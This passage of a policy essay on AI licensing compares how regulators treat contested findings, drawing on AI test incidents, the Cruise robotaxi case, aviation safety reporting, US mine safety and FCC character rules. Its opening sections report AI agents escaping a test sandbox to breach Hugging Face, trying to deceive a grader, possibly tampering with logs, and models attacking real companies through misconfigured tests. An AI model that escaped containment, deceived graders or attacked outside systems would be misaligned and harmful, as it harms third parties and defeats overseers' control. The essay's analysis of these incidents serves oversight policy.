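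According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. Before crediting a developer for an independent investigation, a regulator should find out which questions the investigators were free to ask.

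### Breaches blamed on a misconfigured test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three break-ins. Meta disclosed one case in August. Anthropic and Meta both trace their cases to test environments at Irregular, which runs cybersecurity evaluations for both companies. The models were supposed to attack made-up targets, but a misconfiguration left them with internet access, and they attacked real ones.

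Meta and Anthropic handled blame differently. Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular in a statement carried in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. This promise about repairs does not admit fault, but it is more useful to a regulator than Meta's answer. In a letter about Meta's breach, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asked for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations.

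A contractor's mistake explains how a model got online, but the developer should still have checked that the environment was sealed before running a model with orders to hack there. The same reasoning applies to mistakes by other parties in the Hugging Face case. The agents launched part of their attack from a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. Modal's technology chief, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed the customer for leaving the application open to anyone. He may well be right, but OpenAI was still responsible for containing its own agents. A licence should make its holder answerable for the testers it hires, so that a developer cannot avoid blame by contracting out the work.

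| Case | Agreed | Disputed or unresolved | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Agents escaped the sandbox and entered production systems | Foreseeability; the agents' main motive; whether tampering affected the logs | METR and Redwood staff, on the agents' behaviour; the security firm CrowdStrike, on "key findings" that OpenAI chose |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Claude models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords | How responsibility divides between Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic, together with Irregular |
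| Meta: one unnamed company | A Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service | Whether Irregular's error is a sufficient explanation | Meta, which was still investigating when it announced the case |

The checking was weakest where the companies blamed a contractor. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic conducted its review with Irregular, so the firm whose environment failed helped determine why it failed. In Meta's case, the public had little more than a statement, which Huo (2026) called "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

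### The Cruise suspension

An earlier case from California shows how doubts about a company's honesty over an incident can threaten its permit more than the incident itself. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

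The police considered the other driver most at fault for the accident, and Cruise accepted that its software had mishandled what came next, when its car dragged the pedestrian. The dispute was about what the company told officials the following day. By that morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and later published. Staff planned to show officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

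Luu's detailed notes on the law firm's report give the timeline. An engineer described the car's second movement on Cruise's chat system at 3:45 a.m. Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, at 10:30 a.m. It sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. and, an hour later, a written report that left out the dragging. A second report nine days later also left out the dragging, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed the report to include it.

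California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information as separate grounds. The department let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver. According to *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*, Cruise insisted it had shared the video promptly, but it halted its robotaxis nationwide instead of using its five days to appeal.

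Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed over 200,000 documents and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", but it did not interview the regulators. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile, although companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, and the charge concerned the written report, while much of the law firm's work concerned the meetings. Still, a review that a company commissions should not settle whether that company was honest.

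Fault and candour are separate questions that need different evidence. A regulator judges fault by reconstructing the incident and deciding what a competent company would have prevented. It judges candour by comparing what the company's people knew with what they told officials, which it can often do from messages and submissions while engineers still disagree about the incident. The remedies also differ. Cruise fixed its software with a recall, whereas its dealings with regulators led nine people, several of them senior, to leave in one month, and the chief executive also left.

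A regulator can also act sooner if it treats a lack of candour as a separate ground for action. If the DMV had waited for Cruise to admit the false report, it would have waited 13 months. If California proves its allegation that OpenAI withheld details from investigators, the withholding would count against the company even if a court found the Hugging Face attack unforeseeable.

Regulators should be careful about calling an early mistake dishonest. Cruise's first press statement didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, but the employees interviewed said they did not yet know this. The failure came later, when they knew about the dragging and did not correct the statement. AI developers will make similar mistakes, because their first reports will describe events they do not yet understand. Requiring developers to correct mistakes promptly is fairer than expecting their first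 reports to be right, and it is easier to enforce.

### What reporting costs the developer

If every incident a developer reports automatically counts against its licence, the developer has a reason to conceal incidents. Let *R* be the harm to the developer from reporting an incident, *q* the chance that someone discovers a concealed one, and *C* the total harm to the developer if they do. On average, reporting harms the developer less than concealment only if *R* is less than *q* × *C*.

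Suppose a reported incident leads to an automatic suspension that costs the developer $400 million in lost sales. A concealed incident that comes to light costs $400 million plus a $500 million penalty for dishonesty, so *C* is $900 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, concealment has an expected cost of $90 million, far less than the $400 million for reporting. To remove this advantage through punishment alone, the regulator would have to raise the penalty for dishonesty to $3.6 billion. It could instead raise the chance of discovery to 50%, which would bring the expected cost of concealment to $450 million. Or it could replace the automatic suspension for honest reports with repairs and a short restriction. If these cost $60 million, reporting would be cheaper than concealment even at a 10% chance of discovery.

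Some incidents are much more likely to be discovered than others. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had detected the attack and gone to the police before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent without being found out. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of candour than OpenAI's.

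Fines for dishonesty are usually small. Cruise paid $500,000 in the criminal case and, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, $112,500 to California's utilities commission. Losing its permits cost it far more. Concealment also gets riskier with repetition. If a company hides ten incidents and each has a 10% chance of discovery, there is a 65% chance that at least one comes out. This calculation leaves out the many employees at a large company whose conscience might lead them to report the concealment.

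A developer can also reduce its count without hiding anything, by defining "incident" narrowly or by not looking for incidents. Anthropic found about one break-in per 47,000 runs because it reviewed 141,006 of them. A rival that reviewed none would have no break-ins to report. A regulator that counts incidents without asking how hard each developer searched will give the best scores to the developers that searched least. Developers also have a legal reason to keep their counts low, because California has already used OpenAI's own reports against it in court.

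### How aviation protects voluntary reports

American aviation has addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots, controllers and mechanics report safety issues to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing anything with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Federal regulations bar the FAA from using these reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

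A pilot who reports gets a second protection. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension. The waiver applies only if the pilot filed the report within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. An AI licensing authority could directly copy this practice of waiving the penalty but keeping the finding on record.

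Under a separate scheme for airlines, the FAA generally forgoes a fine if the airline discloses a violation before the agency learns of it, stops it immediately and makes a lasting fix. This scheme is the closer model for AI developers because the company that reports the violation also holds the licence.

In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an association of airlines and authorities, records that the country's air traffic control provider received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Much of the increase came from the new duty to report minor events, so a better measure is the number of reports of aircraft coming too close together, which controllers had always had to report. Those rose from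 15 to between 40 and 50. The incidents themselves are unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers had probably been leaving most of them unreported.

### What the AI laws say about reports

The AI laws do much more to keep incident reports secret than to keep them from being used against the developers that file them. California's SB 53, as enacted, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests. But the office may share them with other state agencies, and the law does not bar the attorney general from suing over their contents. It also does not provide that a report is not an admission of fault.

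SB 53 also leaves developers room to define incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face breach caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a grader, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the incident, because ExploitGym tests for hacking rather than deception. New York's RAISE Act cuts the normal deadline to 72 hours, which makes errors in first reports more likely and a duty to correct them more important.

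Europe's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Officials must keep confidential information secret, but the Commission may still use a report when it considers a fine. The Act gives stronger protection to companies testing a system in an official regulatory sandbox, who are spared fines if they follow the authorities' guidance in good faith, but it does not extend this protection to incident reports.

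Under a 2022 American statute on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, government agencies generally may not base enforcement on information obtained solely through a company's incident report, and courts may not admit the report as evidence. Investigators can still use the underlying facts if they find them independently. An AI licensing law could adopt the same rule, so that reporting an incident would neither trigger a suspension nor prevent one based on independent evidence.

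### Whether bad developers could hide behind disclosure

Critics of protected reporting fear that a careless company will disclose each violation, receive immunity and carry on as before, as happened at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 the airline told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. It then flew them on 1,451 more flights before finishing the inspections, while an FAA supervisor with close ties to the airline accepted the disclosure. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine a year later, after two of its own inspectors had complained, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

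The airline had broken the scheme's central condition, that it stop the violation at once. So the failure lay mostly in enforcement, and the critics are right that written conditions achieve little if the officials who apply them are too friendly with the company. An AI regulator should have an official who does not usually supervise the developer confirm that the danger has ended. Protection should lapse if the report is late or knowingly false, or if the same failure recurs because the developer did not carry out its promised fix. Protection should never stop the regulator from taking interim measures against a hazard that still exists.

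Aviation rules also exclude accidents from protection, and AI law should do the same for incidents that harm outsiders. OpenAI would then have received no immunity for the breach of Hugging Face. Reports of the notes its agents left in Artifactory in May and of the 27 June alert would have qualified, because the problem still looked internal. A regulator would have wanted those reports most, because there was still time to stop the attack.

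## Contested enforcement findings: the evidence from US mine safety

US mine safety provides the best evidence of what happens when a regulator stops waiting for final decisions, because one agency has enforced the same statute both with and without waiting. From 1990, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) could use its toughest sanction only against mines whose violations were final. In March 2013, it began to count violations that the operator was still contesting. The sanction closes parts of a mine and leaves the owner in business, but it depends on a judgement similar to deciding whether an operator is fit to hold a licence, because Congress regarded a pattern of violations as a sign of bad safety management.

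### How the sanction works

In March 1976 two methane explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. According to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013), inspectors had repeatedly cited the mine for the same serious violations. The operator fixed each one and then let it recur. Inspectors could act on individual violations but had no power to act on the pattern, so Congress created that power in 1977.

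The sanction builds on ordinary citations. An inspector who finds a breach of a safety standard issues a citation, and marks the violation as serious if it could "significantly and substantially" contribute to a hazard. The sanction then has four steps:

1. MSHA decides that a mine has a pattern of serious violations and sends the operator a written notice.
2. If an inspector finds another serious violation within 90 days, MSHA orders everyone out of the affected area until the operator has fixed it.
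3. After that first withdrawal order, every new serious violation brings another, however much time has passed.
4. The orders stop only when an inspection of the whole mine finds no serious violations.

An operator can contest a citation before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, but must still fix the hazard by the inspector's deadline. Under the 1990 rule, a contested violation did not count towards a pattern of violations.

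A withdrawal order may close only one section of a mine or stop one machine. The Commission's majority in *Secretary of Labor v. Brody Mining, LLC* (Jordan, Young and colleagues, 2014) considered the continuing threat of further orders a greater burden on the operator.

### The final-orders rule, 1990 to 2013

MSHA took almost 13 years to write rules for the sanction, and the 1990 rules contained two limits that Congress had not imposed. MSHA could use only final citations to identify a mine as having a potential pattern of violations. It then had to send the operator a warning letter and give it a chance to improve before issuing the actual notice.

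*In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010), an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, found that MSHA had issued only one notice, in 2008. MSHA did not enforce it because the Review Commission later modified some of the citations behind it. MSHA also withdrew a warning letter in July 2008, explaining to the auditors that the Commission had reopened citations that had already counted as final (MSHA, 2010). The agency therefore had to deal with reversals even under a rule that counted only final decisions.

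Appeals became a serious obstacle in the rule's last years. Operators were contesting just over 4,000 citations and orders at the end of 2005 and, according to MSHA, close to 59,000 by January 2013. The average time from contest to decision rose from 214 days in 2005 to 601 days in 2011. On another measure, MSHA puts the 2011 average at 534 days and says 82% of citations took less than two years.

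Delays this long made the record that counted against a mine out of date. A mine met the 2012 screening criteria only if, among other things, at least five serious violations of the same standard, or two involving more than ordinary negligence, had become final in the previous 12 months. A violation that took 601 days to become final and then counted for a year could reflect conditions more than two and a half years old.

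MSHA dates the surge in contests to its 2007 revision of civil penalties, so many operators were probably fighting fines. The backlog therefore doesn't prove that operators appealed to escape the sanction. Their motives made little difference to the miners, though, because an appeal kept a violation out of the count for just as long whatever the reason for it.

Appeals also cannot explain most of the 32 years. For the first 13, MSHA had no rule in place. In 2005, after 15 years of the final-orders rule, the average appeal took only seven months, yet MSHA had never issued a notice. The auditors blamed a lack of leadership under several administrations and, after 2007, a complicated computer model with errors in its logic. International Coal News reported that in March 2009 the head of coal mine safety told district managers to select no more than one mine per field office from the screening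 list. Counting contested violations would not have solved any of these problems.

### Why Upper Big Branch escaped

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, the worst American coal mining disaster in nearly 40 years. According to MSHA (2012), investigators blamed the operator and its parent company, Massey Energy, for violating fundamental safety standards. The mine had never received a pattern notice, and MSHA later cited the disaster as a reason to change its rule. But the mine had twice avoided a notice for reasons that did not depend directly on an appeal.

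Robert Cohen, a member of the Review Commission, describes what happened at the Upper Big Branch mine in his dissent from a 2018 order by Althen, Jordan and Young, in *Secretary of Labor v. Pocahontas Coal Company, LLC*. In 2007 inspectors were finding 11.6 serious violations per 100 hours at the mine, and MSHA sent it a warning letter. The mine cut its rate to 5.6, and MSHA withdrew the warning because it accepted any cut of more than 30%. The rate then rose again. The mine escaped because a temporary improvement could end the process, not because of the final-orders rule, which had not prevented the warning.

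The mine escaped a second time in October 2009, when a programming error left eight citations out of the screening. If they had been included, the mine would have received another warning letter. Claims Journal's *Computer Error Kept West Virginia Mine from Receiving Safety Warning* (2010) reports that the missing citations were final and uncontested, so they should have counted even under the old rule.

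Joseph Main, then head of MSHA, said the error "did not have an impact on this tragedy" because the mine had cut its violations by nearly 65% without a warning (Insurance Journal, 2010). That cut would have easily passed the 30% test, so a working program would probably have led to a letter and no sanction. But Main was defending his agency, and his figure is hard to reconcile with Cohen's account of a rising rate unless the two men mean different periods.

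Contests may have mattered indirectly. If Upper Big Branch had many appeals pending in October 2009, they would have lowered its citation count enough that eight missing citations could decide the result. A screening that counted every citation might then have flagged the mine despite the error. Upper Big Branch met the criteria when MSHA tightened its screening after the disaster, according to ISHN's *MSHA puts 13 mines on notice for potential pattern of violations*.

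Cohen thinks the 29 deaths would probably have been avoided if MSHA had used the sanction as Congress intended. That is possible, but a former superintendent of the mine pleaded guilty to conspiring to hide violations from inspectors, and citation counts cannot include violations that inspectors never see. MSHA's internal review found that its own failure to follow policy had "compromised" enforcement at the mine but found no evidence linking its employees' actions to the disaster, according to ISHN's *MSHA inspectors failed to follow policy prior to UBB tragedy*.

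### The 2013 rule and the objections to it

The new rule removed both 1990 limits. MSHA now counted citations from the day an inspector issued them and no longer had to send a warning letter first.

The agency's best legal argument was that its other closure powers already allowed inspectors to act before a judge had reviewed the citations. An inspector can close an area this way if an operator fails to fix a violation in time or repeatedly commits violations through aggravated negligence. Jordan and colleagues agreed that it would be "anomalous" to delay the sanction for repeat offenders longer than these closures.

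Brody Mining, the coal company that brought the case, replied that MSHA counts only final violations when it uses a mine's history to set a fine. The majority answered that a fine punishes previous violations, whereas a pattern notice addresses a mine that currently has a pattern of violations and is therefore dangerous. This distinction is useful for licensing because a regulator has much more reason to wait for a final decision when it punishes past conduct than when it restricts a continuing hazard.

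The first screening under the rule, in September 2013, covered all 14,600 mines under MSHA's authority. Judge Miller (2015) describes the process in *Pocahontas Coal Company, LLC v. Secretary of Labor*. One set of criteria required at least 50 serious violations in 12 months, with high negligence or worse in at least a quarter of them. They also required a high rate of the more severe citations and orders, and worse injuries than the industry average. Only three mines met the criteria. District managers then looked for mitigating circumstances, such as a genuine change of owner, and a panel of officials reviewed their reports before an administrator made the decision.

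Operators had several protections. They could follow their standing each month with an online tool and ask MSHA to correct its data. An operator close to the threshold could also propose a programme of corrective action, which counted in its favour if it worked. After a withdrawal order, the operator could apply for temporary relief, which the Review Commission would consider within 72 hours. The district manager also met representatives of one of the three mines, Affinity, more than a month before the notice, so in practice that operator still received some warning.

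The industry objected mainly that MSHA could close part of a mine over allegations that no judge had examined. An operator could not challenge the notice itself until it had received a withdrawal order. Operators also said that they would no longer be able to correct mistakes in MSHA's data before the sanction took effect. MSHA pointed to the online tool, but commenters replied that the agency and operators often reached different conclusions from the same data.

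How often inspectors are wrong therefore matters a great deal. Both sides in the Brody case accepted that about 19% of contested serious citations in 2009 and 2010 were dismissed or lost their serious classification. Coal Age put the share of serious allegations dismissed after a contest at about 30%. Neither figure measures how often inspectors make mistakes overall, because operators presumably contest the citations they have the best chance of defeating, and some downgrades are concessions made to reach a settlement.

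The Review Commission upheld the rule in August 2014 and rejected the claim that the Constitution required a hearing before the sanction. The same month, a federal appeals court dismissed an industry challenge for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the rule was lawful (Justia, *Nat’l Mining Ass’n v. Sec’y of Labor*, 2014). A later suit in Ohio went into settlement talks in May 2017. The rule was still in force in 2018, when Cohen warned that a settlement could make the sanction useless again.

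### Whether the warning letters worked

MSHA's own figures are the best argument against abolishing the warning letters. From June 2007 to September 2009, MSHA sent 68 letters to 62 operators. Among the mines still operating at the next evaluation, 94% had cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30%, and 77% had a rate at or below the national average for similar mines. The letters achieved this without any closures, and operators could improve while still contesting citations they thought were wrong.

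The improvement often did not last. Within about two years, 13 of the 62 recipients, or 21%, had deteriorated enough to qualify for a second letter. MSHA did not send one to seven of them, generally because it found mitigating circumstances. At 39% of the warned mines, injuries also rose between the first and second years after the letter. Supporters of the new rule said operators were doing just enough to get off the list and then backsliding.

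Both sides read too much into these numbers. MSHA had released Upper Big Branch from its warning for meeting the target of a 30% cut, so the 94% partly shows that mines could meet a target when they had to. Some would have improved anyway, because MSHA chose them after an unusually bad period. Yet the relapse figure also means that 79% did not deteriorate enough to qualify for another letter. Instead of abolishing the letters, MSHA could have dealt with the backsliding more directly by requiring improvement to last for a year or two.

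The results after the reforms do not show which change helped. The number of mines flagged in annual screenings fell from 51 in 2010 to one in 2015, according to the Department of Labor's *Commission decision reinstates MSHA's POV authority over Brody Mining*. But the first screening under the new rule, in September 2013, flagged only three, so most of the fall came before MSHA had issued any notice based on contested violations. Operators had known since February 2011 that the change was coming, however, and MSHA had also revised its screening criteria in 2010. Any of these changes could have made mines safer.

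### Brody Mining

MSHA used the new rule against Brody Mining's No. 1 mine in West Virginia on 24 October 2013. The notice listed 54 citations and orders from the previous 12 months, in four groups: ventilation and methane, emergency escape, roof and wall supports, and inadequate safety examinations. None of them was final, so MSHA could not have used any of them to identify the mine under the old rule.

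The 54 were selected from 253 serious violations that the mine had received in the 12-month review period. An audit also found eight injuries that the company had not reported to MSHA, and an audit the year before had found 29. Brody's owner, Patriot Coal, blamed the mine's previous owner for the violations. But Patriot had bought the mine at the end of December 2012, and so owned it for about nine of the 12 months that the notice covered.

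Brody contested the notice within a week, but a judge dismissed the challenge because no withdrawal order was yet before him. Brody then applied for temporary relief on 4 November. A judge refused on 21 November because the company had not shown that relief would leave miners just as safe. The sanction therefore stayed in force during the appeal.

On 12 May 2014 a coal burst, a sudden violent ejection of coal, killed two miners at Brody. Mining Weekly's *Judge dismisses pattern of violations notice at Patriot’s Brody mine* reports that MSHA cited Patriot for failing to protect the men and for not reporting a similar burst three days earlier. Patriot disputed the investigators' account. When the miners died, MSHA's sanction had already been in force for more than six months, so the deaths are not an argument for acting before appeals end. They don't support waiting either, because a suspended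 sanction would have protected the miners even less.

At a hearing that began in September 2014, Judge William Moran dismissed the notice before taking any evidence. The government had wanted him to decide which violations were serious before it explained why they formed a pattern. Smith, in Rock Products, quotes him calling this approach "fundamentally unfair". Moran then heard 28 of the citations and found 17 serious and 11 not.

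In September 2015 the Review Commission reversed the dismissal in *Secretary of Labor v. Brody Mining, LLC*. Young, Cohen and Nakamura defined a pattern as a history of recurrent serious violations whose nature and relationship to each other show disregard for miners' health or safety. They required no particular number of violations and no proof of intent. They agreed with Moran that the government should normally explain its theory before the hearing, but thought he should have heard the evidence and then asked whether the late explanation had harmed Brody's defence. They sent the case back to him with 29 violations that still counted as serious.

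That figure matches Patriot's statement that 25 of the original 54 had been downgraded or vacated. Moran accounted for 11 of the 25, and the other 14 were among the 26 that the parties had settled out of court. Settlements can reflect bargaining as much as mistakes by inspectors, so MSHA was not necessarily mistaken about all 25. Still, a loss rate of 46% is more than twice the average that both sides had accepted.

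Supporters of early action can point out that 29 serious violations survived, which is a lot for one mine in one year. They can also cite MSHA's report that Brody's rate of serious violations fell 53% after the notice. An operator that wants regulators to wait can reply that MSHA lost nearly half the violations on its list, and that Brody had 76 contests of withdrawal orders pending before anyone had ruled on whether a pattern existed, which is a heavy burden for a company that might turn out to be right.

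Brody's 53% improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because Upper Big Branch had cut its rate by 52% after only a warning letter. Brody's improvement may have lasted longer, since its figure covers almost two years, but MSHA did not compare Brody with similar mines that had received no notice.

A federal appeals court dismissed Brody's challenge to the rule in November 2015, but Cohen's 2018 account of the litigation cites no later ruling on whether the remaining 29 violations formed a pattern. A regulator that waited for this dispute to end would have waited years and might still have no finding to use.

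### How much error a pattern can absorb

In 2014, the majority (Jordan and colleagues) reasoned that even if a third of Brody's 54 violations lost their serious status, enough would remain to support a pattern. Nearly half later lost it, leaving 29. That may still be enough, but the majority underestimated how many contested violations can lose their serious status.

MSHA issued a notice to the Affinity mine on the same day as Brody's, and the evidence against Affinity held up much better. Of the 36 citations and orders listed, two lost their serious status and 34 became final as serious violations. Miller found that those 34 proved a pattern. Across the two mines, 27 of the 90 listed violations, or 30%, did not become final as serious. Two cases are too few to establish a general rate, but the difference between them shows that an average can be a poor guide to a particular file.

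Affinity also showed a weakness in applying a fixed threshold to contested findings. The mine qualified for review partly because at least 25% of its serious violations involved high negligence or worse. Three of those negligence findings were later reduced to moderate, which put the mine below 25%, so it would no longer have met that set of MSHA's criteria. Miller upheld the notice anyway, because the threshold only started a review and was not part of the legal definition of a pattern.

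This was a sensible answer, and it suggests that regulators who count contested findings should check, before acting, whether their decision would still stand without the weakest third or half of them. If three small corrections would change the result, they should use the findings only to open an inquiry.

Affinity's notice ended less satisfactorily. In 2018, after almost five years, the owner agreed to drop its appeal and MSHA agreed to lift the notice immediately. Cohen dissented from the order by Althen and colleagues that closed the appeal, objecting that the statute allows a notice to end only after a clean inspection. Inspectors had issued new withdrawal orders for serious violations at the mine that August. The parties had also initially filed their settlement papers under seal. The settlement made the finding final at the same time as it removed the sanction, so someone reading the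 mine's record later could easily misjudge how the dispute ended.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A regulator needs many findings to show a pattern of violations, and it will rarely have that many about a frontier AI developer. Inspectors recorded 253 serious violations at Brody in one year, so MSHA could still have a case if dozens of them failed. An AI regulator may have two or three contested findings about a developer. Suppose each contested finding has a 19% chance of failing, independently of the others. If a mine had 54 contested findings against it, about ten would be expected to fail. If a developer had two, there would be a 34% chance of at least one failing, which would remove at least half the evidence against it.

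MSHA's screening method also would not work for frontier AI developers. MSHA compared each mine's injuries with an industry average and picked three mines out of 14,600. There are so few frontier developers that one company's bad year could change the average, which makes it a poor benchmark. The regulator would have to examine each case on its own evidence.

Mine inspectors also work with standards tested in decades of litigation, while AI testers still disagree about how many attempts an attack should get and who should grade the answers. Mine regulators once faced similar disagreement. MSHA first proposed a pattern rule in 1980 and withdrew it in 1985, after commenters complained that it was vague. According to the Office of Inspector General, some said that MSHA should not define a pattern while the Review Commission was still redefining a serious violation. MSHA had no pattern rule for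 the next five years. An AI regulator that waits for settled tests could lose as much time, so it would do better to start with facts that do not depend on a test score, such as whether a developer repaired a known fault.

Most mine citations come from government inspectors, so counting them early gives operators little reason to stop reporting. But AI incidents often come to light through developers' own reports, which early counting could discourage.

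The process for lifting the sanction is also harder to copy. A mine can end a pattern of violations sanction by passing one complete inspection. No comparable inspection exists for a frontier developer, whose next model may behave differently from the one the regulator examined. An AI regulator would need to define in advance what the developer must show to have a sanction lifted, for example that an independent tester could not get a model out of the repaired test environment over a stated period.

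The idea of a pattern is still useful when the same fault returns after a repair. OpenAI's agents, for example, got back onto the internet the day after the company had made repairs and restarted its tests, which resembles the history at Scotia. The regulator could act on the recurring fault without first settling whether the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. It could halt that type of test until the repair had held and leave the rest of the company's work alone, much as a withdrawal order closes one section of a mine.

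## Whether findings count before they are final: rules in other sectors

Mine hazards can kill people the same day, so the case for mine inspectors acting before appeals end is unusually strong. Broadcasting, government purchasing and banking are closer to AI licensing, because the authority has to decide whether it can trust an applicant. The US broadcasting regulator generally waits for a court to rule. In 2014 President Obama ordered federal agencies to count findings that companies were still contesting, but the policy lasted less than three years. The EU's highest court has ruled that a public buyer may judge a supplier even while a lawsuit is pending. The euro area's banking supervisor gives a pending case more weight as it advances.

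### Broadcasting: the FCC usually waits

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American radio and television stations and may examine an applicant's "character". For many years it had no written policy on character, and its decisions were inconsistent. It adopted one in 1986 and widened it in 1990. Judge Merrick Garland quotes the main parts of both versions in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000).

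The FCC itself judges breaches of its own rules. For other misconduct, its 1986 policy counted only cases in which a court or another agency had ruled, and only if they involved fraud on the government, criminal dishonesty or broadcast-related breaches of competition law. The 1990 version added all felony convictions. On its face, the policy requires a ruling but not the end of every appeal, so a finding can count earlier than it would under a rule that accepts only final decisions.

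The policy has an exception for misconduct outside broadcasting that is bad enough to "shock the conscience" and draw almost universal condemnation. The FCC may consider such conduct before any court or other agency has ruled on it. The FCC can also make a conditional grant, which approves an application while a case is pending and reserves the FCC's right to act on the outcome. The station stays on the air, and its owner cannot argue later that the approval prevents the FCC from considering the earlier conduct.

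The main reason for waiting is that courts and other agencies have the expertise to determine whether someone broke the law. The FCC usually leaves that decision to them, according to the Broadcast Law Blog. The main objection is that this makes the FCC too lenient. In 1990 its chairman, Alfred Sikes, criticised a policy that ignored even murder, saying, "There is no scarcity of law-abiding citizens interested in being broadcast licensees" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Later that year the FCC widened the list of relevant crimes but continued to wait for a ruling.

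The case Garland decided shows how long the wait can be. In April 1991, prosecutors charged Michael Rice, the sole owner of three companies with five radio stations, with sexually abusing teenagers. A court convicted him in August 1994 of 12 felonies against five children. The FCC ordered a hearing in October 1995, four and a half years after the charges, and eventually revoked the licences. It might have been able to act before the conviction under its exception for crimes that shock the conscience, since it put Rice's crimes in that category. But the adjudication rule does not explain the whole delay, because 13 months of it came after the verdict.

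Rice's companies had meanwhile told the FCC that he no longer had any role in running the stations. The FCC found that he was extensively involved and that the companies had deliberately misled it. The companies' lawyers conceded in court that the deception alone would justify revocation. The FCC could judge whether a licensee had lied to it without a criminal verdict, just as California could judge Cruise's candour before anyone had determined who was at fault for the crash.

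Under the rule, a licence can also depend on how a case ends procedurally. In 1996 the FCC renewed the licences of Kravis, a radio company whose president and sole shareholder had faced charges of possessing and exhibiting child pornography. A court had put him on probation under a procedure that allowed the charges to be erased, so the FCC had no conviction to count. Garland held that it was reasonable to draw the line at adjudication, without deciding whether removing that line would also be reasonable.

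Settlements create a similar gap. NBC Telemundo opposed renewing the licence of KAZA-TV, a rival station in Los Angeles, citing alleged securities violations by the broadcaster TV Azteca. The licensee replied that the allegations could not count because a consent decree had settled them, according to an FCC document in the dispute. The FCC renewed the licence, according to ArtsJournal's *Feds Have ‘Character Qualifications’ For Broadcasters?* If regulators generally accepted the licensee's argument, a company could permanently keep an allegation off its record by paying to settle it.

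### Government contracts: counting everything at once

Obama's Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order of July 2014 required companies bidding for federal contracts worth more than $500,000 to disclose "any administrative merits determination, arbitral award or decision, or civil judgment" against them from the previous three years. The order covered 14 federal labour laws and executive orders, along with equivalent state laws. An "administrative merits determination" could be a citation, a notice of unpaid wages or an agency's complaint, even if the company was contesting it and no judge had reviewed it. Under the earlier rules, contractors reported only completed proceedings that concerned government awards.

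A contracting officer then had to decide whether the company had "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics". An adviser on labour law had three business days to report on the violations. A company could point to mitigating circumstances or sign an agreement to improve its compliance.

The government's reason was that companies that obey labour law do public work more efficiently. Its evidence for counting contested findings was weak, because the studies it cited dealt mostly with severe violations in closed cases. It expected the new requirements to cost $474 million in the first year, with contractors bearing nearly all of it, and could not quantify the benefits.

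Trade associations sued in *Associated Builders and Contractors of Southeast Texas v. Rung*. On 24 October 2016, the day before the rule was due to take effect, Judge Marcia Crone blocked the disclosure requirements nationwide. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2016) gives several grounds:

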